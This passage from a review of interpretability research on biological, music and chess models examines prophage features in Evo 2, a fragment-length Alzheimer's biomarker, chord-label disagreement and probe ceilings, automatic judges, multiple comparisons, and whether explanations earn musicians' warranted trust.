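The best-studied feature responds to prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It also activates on CRISPR spacers, the fragments of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections. The feature activated as before when the team replaced the spacers with scrambled sequences. They conclude that Evo 2 associates the location with viruses and hasn't merely memorised viral sequences. The feature can therefore activate on non-viral DNA, so its activity alone can't identify a virus.

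*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it activated cleanly on the prophages, while in others it was noisy or activated elsewhere. After smoothing and filtering, its signal had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.636, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is chance. A classifier trained on Evo 2's states scored 0.680.

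A single feature therefore did nearly as well as a trained classifier. However, the conventional program geNomad scored about 0.79, and the Evo 2 team had used geNomad's annotations to find the feature. Some of the signal may also be present in an untrained model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell viral from bacterial DNA using the states of another genome model. The classifier scored 0.951 when the genome model was trained and 0.583 when its weights were random.

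Their study also gives a rare estimate of how often unannotated hits are real. At least two of the models they tested had marked 305 regions as viral that didn't overlap any annotated prophage. The researchers reviewed the genes in each region by hand:

| Result of the review | Regions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Likely virus | 22 | 7% |
| Possible virus | 92 | 30% |
| Weak signs of a virus | 113 | 37% |
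| Other mobile or acquired DNA | 47 | 15% |
| Unlikely to be a virus | 31 | 10% |

The database did have gaps, but only 7% of the regions were clear examples of them. Many others contain DNA that moves between genomes as viruses do and that the models treat as similar to viral DNA. The regions came from the models' classifiers, not from the prophage feature, so the feature's rate could differ.

Steering Evo 2 is less advanced. The Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* states that the autoencoder can control features to generate specific DNA sequences, but Goodfire reports only "early signs of life" and says more research is needed.

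### Checks against laboratory measurements

Agreement between databases is a limited test because they may share the same gaps. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* instead compares features with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect a protein. Mutations that reduced a feature below its normal activity at more positions caused a greater loss of function in the experiments. The researchers did not use these measurements to train the autoencoder, so this is good evidence that the features track something real. However, the evidence only covers features that already match an annotation, and ESM-2 was already good at predicting the effects of mutations.

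*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* uses autoencoder features to find amino acids that may help nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, withstand heat. Some of these amino acids have uncharacterised roles. The autoencoder learned from a model that had already been trained on heat measurements, so its features may reflect whatever that model used to predict those measurements, including shortcuts like the amino acid counts that Adams and colleagues found. Changing the candidate amino acids in real nanobodies and measuring the effect on stability would show which ones matter.

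### From a model's features to a blood test

The most ambitious claim concerns detecting Alzheimer's disease from blood. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA, including such fragments, and on methylation, a chemical marking that helps control which genes are active. The company then trained a classifier on Pleiades' internal states to detect Alzheimer's in blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

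Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes how the two companies investigated what the classifier relied on. Probes could easily recover both methylation and fragment length from the model's states. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length, although the researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

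They then tested whether fragment length could detect the disease without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the original group. They tested a simple classifier using these 11 measures on 25 people from a separate study. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, where 0.5 is chance.

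| Measurements | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This is a stronger check than finding a missing label in another database, because the prediction concerned new people and could have failed. But with only 25 people, fragment length could be anything from a nearly useless test to an excellent one. The intervals for fragment length and methylation also overlap widely, so the data don't firmly establish that fragment length works better.

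The test also can't show why fragment length is informative. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect the disease or a confounding factor in how the data were collected. The separate group makes an artefact of the original study less likely, but an artefact could still affect both groups. The classifier performed at chance (0.51) on a Parkinson's dataset, which suggests that it doesn't detect brain disease in general, although differences between the datasets could also explain this.

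On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The detailed report more cautiously describes the work as an early proof of concept whose main contribution is a way to decide which hypotheses to test first. The evidence fits the report's description better. Researchers already used fragment length to look for cancer, so they might have tried it for Alzheimer's anyway, but the model gave them a reason to try it before many other candidates. Validation in larger groups is under way.

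## Limits that come from musical data, labels and evaluation

Most tests of music models compare the model with labels that someone wrote or with scores assigned by another model, so the results are only as reliable as those labels and scores. A laboratory experiment can sometimes settle a doubtful label on a protein, but none can settle whether a bar of Beethoven contains a tonic chord or a delayed dominant.

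### When analysts disagree

Koops, de Haas and colleagues (2019), in *Annotator subjectivity in harmony annotations of popular music*, had four experts write down the chords of 50 pop songs by ear. On average, two experts agreed on the root of the chord for 76% of a song's length, and on one song they almost never agreed. In Rick James's "Super Freak", one heard chords on D where another heard A minor. The bass riff suggests D and the piano suggests A. The guitarists and pianists among the experts tended to follow their own instruments.

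These differences aren't random. Poltronieri, Serra and Rocamora (2025), in *From Discord to Harmony*, compared the experts with randomly generated chord sequences, which agreed on only 15% of roots. The experts' full chord labels matched 57% of the time, but their chords shared 79% of their notes. If matching labels count as complete overlap, labels that differ still share about half their notes, compared with 15% for the random sequences. Many of the disagreements also fit a chord's role in the key. *Explaining harmonic inter-annotator disagreement* (2020) reports that a theory of harmonic function explains 82% of the same dataset, while methods based on shared notes explain 66%.

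Disagreement limits how well any probe can do. Suppose that a share p_c of all analysts would choose label c at a given moment. Then the chance that two analysts agree, and the accuracy of a perfect probe that always gives the most popular label, are

agreement = Σ p_c²

best accuracy = max p_c

The highest accuracy a probe can reach in predicting a new analyst's chord label always lies between the rate at which two analysts agree and the square root of that rate. If 84% of analysts hear C major and 16% hear A minor, two of them agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and the best probe matches a new analyst 84% of the time. If analysts instead all agree on 46% of moments and split evenly between two chords on the rest, two of them still agree 73% of the time, but the best probe also matches a new analyst only 73% of the time.

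| What the labels include | Agreement | Ceiling for a probe | Best chord recogniser, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 76% | 76–87% | 86% |
| Major or minor chord | 73% | 73–85% | 86% |
| Major or minor chord, inversion | 67% | 67–82% | 83% |
| Chord with sevenths | 60% | 60–77% | 63% |
| Chord with sevenths, inversion | 54% | 54–73% | 61% |

Koops and colleagues treat agreement between annotators as the ceiling for system performance. They conclude that the best systems, which exceed it by about ten points, have adapted to the habits of particular annotators. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the scores, because only two of the five exceed the upper limit in the table, by about a point each, and the systems' test songs only partly overlap with the 50 in the study. Training a probe on one analyst's labels and testing it on another's would be a stricter check.

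Other studies found higher agreement. *DECIBEL* (2020) cites a study in which five musicians differed on about 10% of the chords in 20 songs. Two analysts of rock songs agreed on 94% of chord roots, but they had discussed their analyses and corrected what they considered errors.

Analysts who read a score can see which notes are sounding, so they probably agree more often than people who work by ear, but they still disagree. In *Theme And Variation Encodings with Roman Numerals (TAVERN)* (Devaney, Arthur and colleagues, 2015), pairs of doctoral students, all following the same textbook, labelled variations by Mozart and Beethoven. In one bar in the key of A, one student wrote V with a seventh (E–G sharp–B–D) and the other wrote vii° (G sharp–B–D). A third student chose vii° because the bar contains no E. The first two had still agreed on the passage's role in the phrase. A feature that detects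 G sharp, B and D could be useful under either analysis, but it would match only one of the labels. The study doesn't report how often the students disagreed.

Some disagreements come from the labelling system. In C major, composers often delay the dominant chord by first writing C and E over a bass G. *Dilemmadata* (Hentschel, Karystinaios and colleagues, 2026) combined two large collections of labelled scores and found that one treats this chord as a dominant, while the other labels it as an inverted tonic or gives it its own symbol. This chord is the seventh most frequent harmony in the combined data. A probe trained on both collections without converting their labels would have to give different answers for the same notes.

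Neither Koops and colleagues nor Devaney and colleagues measured agreement on keys, so their studies don't set a ceiling on a key probe's accuracy. Key labels can also be too coarse. The probes in *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* had to predict the key of the whole chorale from each bar. If a chorale in C major spends four bars in A minor, a model that correctly tracks the local key would be marked wrong in those bars. Chorales often move to the relative key, so some of the probes' confusions between relative keys may correctly describe the local key.

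### Findings about the notation

Event tokens make harmonic labels harder to assign, because a held note has only one pitch token. If a bass G lasts for three bars while the chords above it change from G major to C major and back, a researcher who labels that token with the first chord ignores the other two.

The choice of unit can change a score even when the model's answers stay the same. Suppose a probe is right throughout a bar with one held three-note chord and wrong throughout the next bar, which has sixteen fast notes. Its accuracy is 50% if every time slice counts equally, but about 16% (3 of 19) if every note does. Hentschel and colleagues converted one collection from about 100,000 labelled slices to more than 750,000 labelled notes, so results on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

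Time slices solve the held-note problem but spread attention thinly over long sequences. The analysis of the 144-head harmony model sums the weights in eight-by-eight blocks, which can hide differences between heads. A block reaches the threshold of 0.8 if 80% of one slice's attention goes to a single other slice, or if eight slices each spread 10% of theirs across the block. Both patterns count as the same connection between two beats, although the first is a precise link and the second is diffuse attention.

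Text formats add symbols that make no sound. When Yu and colleagues looked for a style direction in YuE2's ABC scores, they found that a plain average over the first 128 tokens would give nearly half its weight to header formatting, which barely varies with style. Their own weighting reduces this problem.

Writing the same piece in two ways can help show whether an attention head responds to the music or to its notation. An ABC header sets the unit of note length, so halving the unit and doubling each note's length multiplier changes many tokens without changing the music. A head that tracks harmony should behave much the same in both versions, whereas one that responds to particular digits should behave differently. The test's weakness is that the model may have seen one version's spelling much less often in training.

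### A narrow range of music

The models and tests in these studies mostly cover Bach chorales, European folk tunes, classical piano music and Western pop. Even Hentschel and colleagues' collection of 1,621 pieces, the largest of its kind, consists of Western tonal music. The style study included "Chinese traditional" only as a wrong answer option for its automatic judges.

Lin and Xia tested their chord features on Chinese and Japanese pop, but with the same major and minor labels they used for Western songs. This shows that the features work on other recordings, but not that the model has learned another musical system. Many Arabic scales contain steps of about three quarters of a tone, so some of their notes fall between the twelve pitch classes. Standard MIDI note numbers have no value for these notes, so a model that reads only those numbers can't represent them directly. A method that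 shifts recordings by semitones and looks for rings of twelve would also suit these scales poorly.

Cultural knowledge affects labels within Western music too. In "Johnny B. Goode", Chuck Berry's guitar alternates between the fifth and sixth degrees above the root. Koops and colleagues explain that listeners who know the blues tend to hear major chords there, although the pattern lacks the third that would make them major. A probe's "major" label must therefore reflect a convention of the style or information from other instruments.

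An unbalanced collection can also inflate a probe's accuracy. Of the 1,060 phrases in TAVERN, 917 are in major keys, so a probe that always predicts "major" would be right 86.5% of the time.

### Edits that make the music strange

The easiest way to make a pair of passages for patching is to change a note, but the new note may affect the model's output simply because it is unexpected. The model's continuations should favour a particular new chord if the edit changes how it interprets the harmony, and vary widely if it is only reacting to an unexpected note. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* found some of both results with its edited cadences.

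A researcher could measure how odd an edit is from the model's own predictions:

surprise = −ln(probability of the note, given the music before it)

If the model gives the original B a probability of 0.4 and the edited B flat 0.002, the surprise rises from 0.9 to 6.2. The control would be another edit that has a surprise of about 6.2 but leaves the chord's role intact. If that edit disrupted the cadence just as often, we could conclude little about harmony from the result.

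Real music contains some ready-made pairs. In TAVERN's themes and variations, the harmony stays mostly the same while the rhythm and texture change. Devaney and colleagues show a theme with a ii chord in its second-to-last bar and a variation with IV in the same place. If researchers copied model states between such passages, both inputs would be music that a composer wrote. But the texture also differs, so they would need many pairs to separate its effect from that of the chord.

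Knowing how people continue the edited passages would also help in judging a model's continuations. In *Chord Embeddings* (2021), participants added a chord to the end of a progression, and two participants chose the same chord only 22.5% of the time. Among those with the most musical training, agreement was 18%. People would probably agree more after a clear dominant, but varied continuations aren't by themselves a sign that a model handles the passage poorly.

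### Automatic judges

Listening tests are slow, so many studies score their output with CLAP, a language model or a Fréchet distance. Yu and colleagues scored their steering with CLAP and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the same two judges they had used to select their lyrics. When a song failed the first CLAP check, they regenerated it until a version passed. Of the resulting 640 songs, 569 passed both judges.

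The researchers computed the main steering direction from scores written without a style description, which limits the circularity. The filter affected which lyrics they used but not how the music was written. Keeping lyrics for which style prompts had worked should also favour the prompt over the circuit. But any blind spot the judges have would affect both the selection and the results.

CLAP can miss damage to the written score. At four times the chosen steering strength, all the score headers were corrupted, yet CLAP still recognised the intended style in 11 of 16 songs. Yu and colleagues rightly did not count this as control. CLaMP 3, a model that can evaluate the written score, rarely recognised the circuit's funk and blues scores. It seldom recognised blues even when a style prompt was used, so the problem may be CLaMP 3 itself.

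Language models can be reasonable annotators for some tasks. *Exploring the Feasibility of LLMs for Automated Music Emotion Annotation* (2025) compared GPT-4o with three experts who labelled emotions in music, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.613 against the experts' majority vote, while pairs of experts averaged 0.561. GPT-4o's higher score doesn't show that it is better than the experts, because a majority vote is usually less erratic than one person's labels. Comparing each expert with the majority wouldn't be fair either, because the majority includes that expert's own vote.

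To compute a Fréchet distance, a model first turns each piece into a list of numbers. If there were only one number per piece, the squared distance between two sets of pieces would be

(difference between the averages)² + (difference between the spreads)²

Suppose the reference pieces have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with most near 0. A generated set with half its pieces at −1 and half at 1 has the same average and standard deviation, so the distance is zero even though the sets are quite different. The cadence study nevertheless lists this distance under "perceptual quality".

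### Picking the best result

MusicGen's large version has 1,536 attention heads, and a researcher who probes them all will find some that score well by chance. Suppose none of the heads contains information about whether a clip is in a major or minor key. On 100 balanced test clips, each probe would score around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of 1,536 independent probes would reach about 67%. With 1,000 clips, the best would reach about 55%. Real heads aren't independent, so the best score would be somewhat lower.

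The same problem arises when researchers try several layers or steering strengths and report the one with the largest effect, as the cadence study did for steering strength. Several controls address this:

- Researchers can choose the head, layer or strength on one set of pieces and report the result on another. All versions of a piece, including transpositions and variations, should stay in the same set.
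- They can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search, including the choice of the best head. Shuffling the labels only for the winning head would miss the advantage that came from the search.
- They can compare the chosen components with random ones of the same number, and with an intervention of the same size. The style circuit uses so many of YuE2's heads that a random set would often overlap with it, so Yu and colleagues drew their random heads from those the circuit had left out.
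- They can make the standard of evidence stricter as the number of tests grows. Yu and colleagues ran 80 tests of whether style was readable at a given position and used Holm's correction, under which the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/80, or about 0.0006. Style was readable in 79 of the 80 tests.

In those 80 tests, Yu and colleagues also shuffled the labels in a way that accounted for which lyrics were related. Their 128 texts came from 32 originals with four variants each, so treating the variants as unrelated would have overstated the amount of evidence.

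### Towards shared tests

Language researchers can compare steering methods on AxBench, which tests them all with the same concepts, models and scores. Most of the music studies use their own data and measures, so it is hard to tell whether, for example, the composer vectors work better than the style circuit.

SynTheory is the closest thing to a shared benchmark in these studies, because separate teams have used it for probing, for steering and to search for pitch helices. Its labels are certain because a program generated every clip. But the clips are short and artificial, and the dataset doesn't define what should happen after an intervention.

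Scores with more than one analysis could cover part of what SynTheory leaves out. Hentschel and colleagues found 99 pieces in both of their source collections. Both collections took 70 of these from the same Beethoven corpus, so 29 have separate analyses. Hentschel and colleagues propose using the overlapping pieces to replace single correct labels with probabilities. A probe would then score well if it gave high probability to the analysts' shared reading where they agree and divided its probability between their readings where they differ.

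## Whether explanations earn the trust of musicians and other experts

Even a well-tested explanation is useful to a musician only if it helps them decide when to believe the model. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) defines trust in relation to a contract, which is a specific thing the model should do. A person trusts the model to do it if they believe it can and accept the risk that it won't. Asking a theory teacher whether they trust a chord label they can check at a glance therefore doesn't measure trust, because nothing is at risk.

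A model is trustworthy if it can fulfil the contract, and a person's trust in it is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes that trust. If trust is warranted, secretly making the model worse should reduce it. Someone who trusts a harmony program because it displays beautiful scores would keep trusting it after such a change, so their trust is unwarranted even if the program is accurate.

Reliance is different from trust. Jacovi and colleagues use the word only for depending on things that we don't credit with intentions, such as a stool. In experiments it usually means behaviour that researchers can count, such as adopting the model's answer. A student in a hurry may copy the model's label without trusting it.

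Explanations can make people rely on a model more without making their answers more accurate. Suppose a model labels 100 passages as major or minor and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a student accepts 70 of the right labels and 8 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the student accepts 78 of the right labels and 16 of the wrong ones. Acceptance rises from 78% to 94%, but the student gets 82 answers correct both times, because accepting 8 more right labels is offset by accepting 8 more wrong ones.

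### Le's claim about musicians

Le cites no study to support the claim that musicians more readily trust models whose feedback agrees with established theory, and the experiments on the harmony model don't test it. The listening tests in the steering and autoencoder studies don't address it either, since participants matched clips, chose labels or rated the sound.

Le's claim may well be true, but it concerns only whether the model's reasoning matches the user's idea of good reasoning. According to Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation creates warranted trust only if the user also understands the model's true reasoning. An unfaithful explanation that matches the user's idea of good reasoning can still produce trust, but that trust is unwarranted.

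A faithful explanation can also be useful when it reveals bad reasoning. For example, a musician who knows that a program identifies the key from the final bass note can ignore its answers for extracts that stop partway through a piece. The explanation doesn't make the program more accurate, but it lets the musician predict when it will fail.

### Different users, different contracts

Composers mostly need to know what a control will do. Wei, Modrzejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Prevailing Research Areas for Music AI in the Era of Foundation Models*, point out that text prompts usually set the genre or mood of a whole piece. They want composers to be able to give instructions that refer to music theory and change over time, such as starting with a rising melody and later moving the key up two semitones. A slider called "darker" should make the music darker without changing the melody.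 Measuring the slider's side effects is a better test of this than describing the network.

Musicologists want to learn about the music, so they need explanations in musical terms and evidence that a pattern doesn't come from the notation or the training data. Performers would probably care more about where in the score something happens. For example, a pianist could more easily use a model's prediction that a phrase ends in bar 12 if the explanation marked the notes responsible for it.

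Teachers perhaps require the most of explanations, because students often can't check what they are told. A student who gets a correct label with a false reason could learn a rule that fails on the next exercise. Since trained analysts disagree about many chords, a teacher would also want to know when a second answer is defensible.

### Explaining a composer classifier

Most explanations of music models highlight parts of the input, such as cells in a grid of pitches and times. *Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier* (Foscarin, Hoedt and colleagues, 2022) argues that a single cell means little to a musicologist, and tries to explain a classifier through musical concepts instead. The classifier picks which of 13 composers wrote a 20-second piano excerpt and is right 93% of the time. It is a ResNet-50, a convolutional network designed for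 images, with no attention heads.

The researchers defined three concepts, each with 30 excerpts: Alberti bass (a left-hand pattern that plays the notes of a chord one after another), music that is difficult to play, and contrapuntal texture (several independent voices). For each concept, they trained a linear probe to separate the network's internal states for these excerpts from its states for random ones, and took the probe's weights as a direction v. They then computed

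sensitivity = ∇g · v

Here ∇g is the gradient of one composer's score with respect to the internal state. If the gradient for Mozart is (3, −1) and v is (1, 2), the sensitivity is 3 − 2 = 1, so a small step in the concept's direction, which is like steering with a very small vector, raises Mozart's score. The final measure is the share of a composer's excerpts with a positive sensitivity. The table lists the composers for whom this share differed significantly from one half.

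| Concept | Raises the score of | Lowers the score of |
|---|---|---|
| Alberti bass | Bach, Haydn, Mozart, Beethoven, Brahms | Chopin, Liszt, Debussy, Scriabin, Rachmaninoff |
| Difficult to play | Schumann, Liszt, Scriabin, Rachmaninoff | Bach, Haydn, Mozart |
| Contrapuntal texture | Bach, Mozart | Schubert, Chopin, Liszt, Debussy |

Foscarin and colleagues expected Alberti bass to matter for Mozart and counterpoint to matter for Bach, but the link between Alberti bass and Bach or Brahms surprised them. They suggest the network may have confused the concept with something else, since all the Alberti bass examples also have simple harmony.

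But the expected result for Bach has a bigger problem, because all the examples of contrapuntal texture are Bach fugues. The direction may simply represent Bach's style, in which case it would raise Bach's score whether or not the network recognises counterpoint. Using fugues by Buxtehude or Telemann as the examples would distinguish counterpoint from Bach's style.

The researchers also tried a method without predefined concepts. It breaks the network's activations into components and finds the excerpts in which each component is strongest. The musicologist then has to work out what those excerpts have in common. This method requires a network like theirs, with convolutional layers and no negative activations. The version with labelled examples would also work on a transformer.

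In the experiments with the three concepts, the researchers themselves judged which results made musical sense. Musicologists could test the explanations by using them, for example to predict which new excerpts the network will attribute to the wrong composer.

### Editing a score until the cadence disappears

A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the input that would have changed the model's answer. *MUSE-Explainer* (Hilaire, Karystinaios and Widmer, 2025) generates such changes for a graph neural network that detects perfect cadences. The network treats each note as a point and connects notes that start together, overlap or follow one another.

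Their program can change a note's pitch, starting time or length, and can add or remove notes. It learns which edits to make by reducing

loss = λ × (error on the desired label) + (distance from the original score)

A larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the answer and less on keeping the score similar. Each run produces ten versions of the score, each with one more edit than the last.

Hilaire and colleagues tested four settings on five of Mozart's piano sonatas, with five runs per piece. The program made the network stop detecting a cadence in 92% to 100% of runs, with about two edits on average. It made the network detect a cadence where it had found none in only 8% to 32% of runs. The researchers attribute this partly to the rarity of cadences, which makes the network favour "no cadence". Spoiling a cadence is also much easier than writing one.

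In one example, the dominant moves to the tonic, but some notes are suspended (held over from the previous chord, so that they resolve late), and the network marks the cadence where they resolve. Removing one suspended note changed the network's answer. An analyst can see the edit in the score and listen to it, which is an advantage over a list of attention weights. Hilaire and colleagues acknowledge that other edits are harder to interpret, because an added note could break up a chord or affect the network in several other ways.

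The study describes the edited scores as musically coherent, but its rules mainly ensure that the scores are valid, and a valid score can still contain a note that no composer would write. The study also doesn't compare these edits with random ones. If two random edits near a cadence usually changed the answer too, the notes that the program chose would explain little.

The evaluation counts changed answers and edits and measures computing time, so it doesn't show whether analysts understand the network better afterwards. The edits also don't show how the network reaches its answer. Neither study explains the inner workings of an attention model.

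### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether experts can learn from a model's internal states. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that human players don't use, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. AlphaZero combines a search through possible moves with a convolutional network rather than a transformer.

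To find a concept, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line that it had considered. They looked for a direction v in the network's internal space that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the internal state along the chosen line, z⁻ is the state along the worse line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Suppose the states are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the chosen line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) along the other. The direction (1, 0) works, because the first number is higher along the chosen line at both steps. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second step. (A vector of zeros would also satisfy the condition as written, so a practical version needs some minimum difference.)

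Two filters then removed most of the candidates:

- A concept had to be teachable. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on examples, and tested it on new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- A concept had to be new. The researchers tried to reconstruct v from the network's states for AlphaZero's games and from its states for human games, and kept v only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1%.

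About 17 in every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. Passing the second is only indirect evidence of novelty, because some players could know a concept that doesn't appear in the sample of human games.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

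| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated the bishop to the same square. The weakness makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on that concept, and called one of its ideas useful but "not natural".

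Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because whole-number changes that fit these counts and add up to 11 puzzles must have a standard error of at least 0.3. A sign test comparing the eight improvements with the two declines gives a p-value of about 0.11. The gain may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

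The study also has no control group. The researchers acknowledge that the solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, although they think players this strong are less susceptible to that. Other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to equally difficult positions chosen at random. The players saw only moves, and the researchers used the internal states only to choose which positions they studied, so this comparison would test whether choosing positions that way made a difference. The researchers did run this kind of control on earlier versions of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of a concept.

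The study doesn't measure trust, and the grandmasters hardly needed it. They could work through a surprising move and see why it was good.

### Familiar explanations and informative ones

Musicians can see immediately whether an explanation agrees with music theory, but only experiments can show whether it is faithful to the model. Developers who choose the explanations musicians like best will therefore tend to favor those that agree with theory, whether or not they are faithful.

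Le gives an example of how a familiar idea can mislead. People often associate sadness with minor keys, but the Chopin étude known as "Tristesse" (sadness) is in E major. Many users would accept the explanation that a text-to-music program made a piece sad by choosing a minor key, even if the program had only slowed the tempo.

Researchers face the same temptation. Foscarin and colleagues looked for a hidden cause behind the surprising link between Alberti bass and Bach. They didn't do so for the expected link between counterpoint and Bach, although the choice of examples was a more obvious problem there. They do warn that there is no proof that the network understands any of the concepts as a listener would.

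Familiar concepts may also describe only part of a model. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy falls to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which account for its better play. An explanation in ordinary chess terms could therefore describe the early layers accurately and still miss much of what makes the model strong. However, the deeper layers might contain the same concepts in a form that is harder to read, as Othello-GPT did with disc colours.

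An unfamiliar explanation may only describe a quirk of the model, such as YuE2's tendency to write metal in D sharp minor, rather than reveal something new.

Some evidence suggests that explanations and displays can make people too confident, and that expertise may not be enough to protect them. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface made doctors more confident in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy. They also cite work by Kaur and colleagues, who found that even data scientists with some mathematical understanding of the models can develop unwarranted trust. These findings concern confidence and trust, so a study of musicians should also count the wrong answers they accept.

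### An experiment with musicians

Researchers could test this with a key-finding model that has a known flaw. They could train it on passages that always end on the tonic, so that it learns to rely on the final bass note. To confirm that it does, they could change that note and check whether the model's answer changes. They would then test musicians on passages, some of which do not end on the tonic. Several analysts should agree on the key of each passage.

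1. Each musician names the key of a passage, sees the model's answer, and then gives a final answer. Payment depends on accuracy, and the passages are hard enough to make the model's help worth having.
2. One group sees only the model's answer. A second group also sees a false but familiar explanation, which highlights a progression in the passage that supports the model's answer. A third group sees the true explanation, which highlights the final bass note.
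3. All groups see the same passages and the same answers, and nobody learns which answers were right until the end.
4. The researchers count how many right and wrong answers each group accepts. They also ask the musicians to predict the model's answers to new passages.

If agreement with theory persuades musicians, the second group should accept the most wrong answers. If faithful explanations help, the third group should reject more of the wrong answers on passages that stop away from the tonic and predict the model's behavior best. The third group might also distrust the model so much that it rejects right answers, so the researchers need to count rejections of both right and wrong answers.

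The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose people accept 40% of wrong answers when shown the true explanation and 60% when shown the false one. Detecting this difference 80% of the time would take about 95 independent judgements per group. Judgements by the same person aren't independent, so if each musician sees ten wrong answers and the correlation between their judgements is 0.2, each group needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many judgements. That is about 27 musicians per group, or 81 across three groups.

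The researchers could then secretly replace the model with a better or worse one, as Jacovi and colleagues propose. Musicians whose trust is warranted should start accepting more of the answers if the new model is better and fewer if it is worse.

A second experiment could test whether musicians can learn something new from a model, as the grandmasters may have done. One group would study passages from Schubert's songs that strongly activate an unfamiliar feature, and a control group would study the same number of randomly chosen passages. Both groups would then listen to Schubert songs they don't know that activate the feature, and guess the next chord when the music stops partway through. Researchers would score the guesses against the chords Schubert wrote, so no one would have to judge whether the feature sounded convincing.
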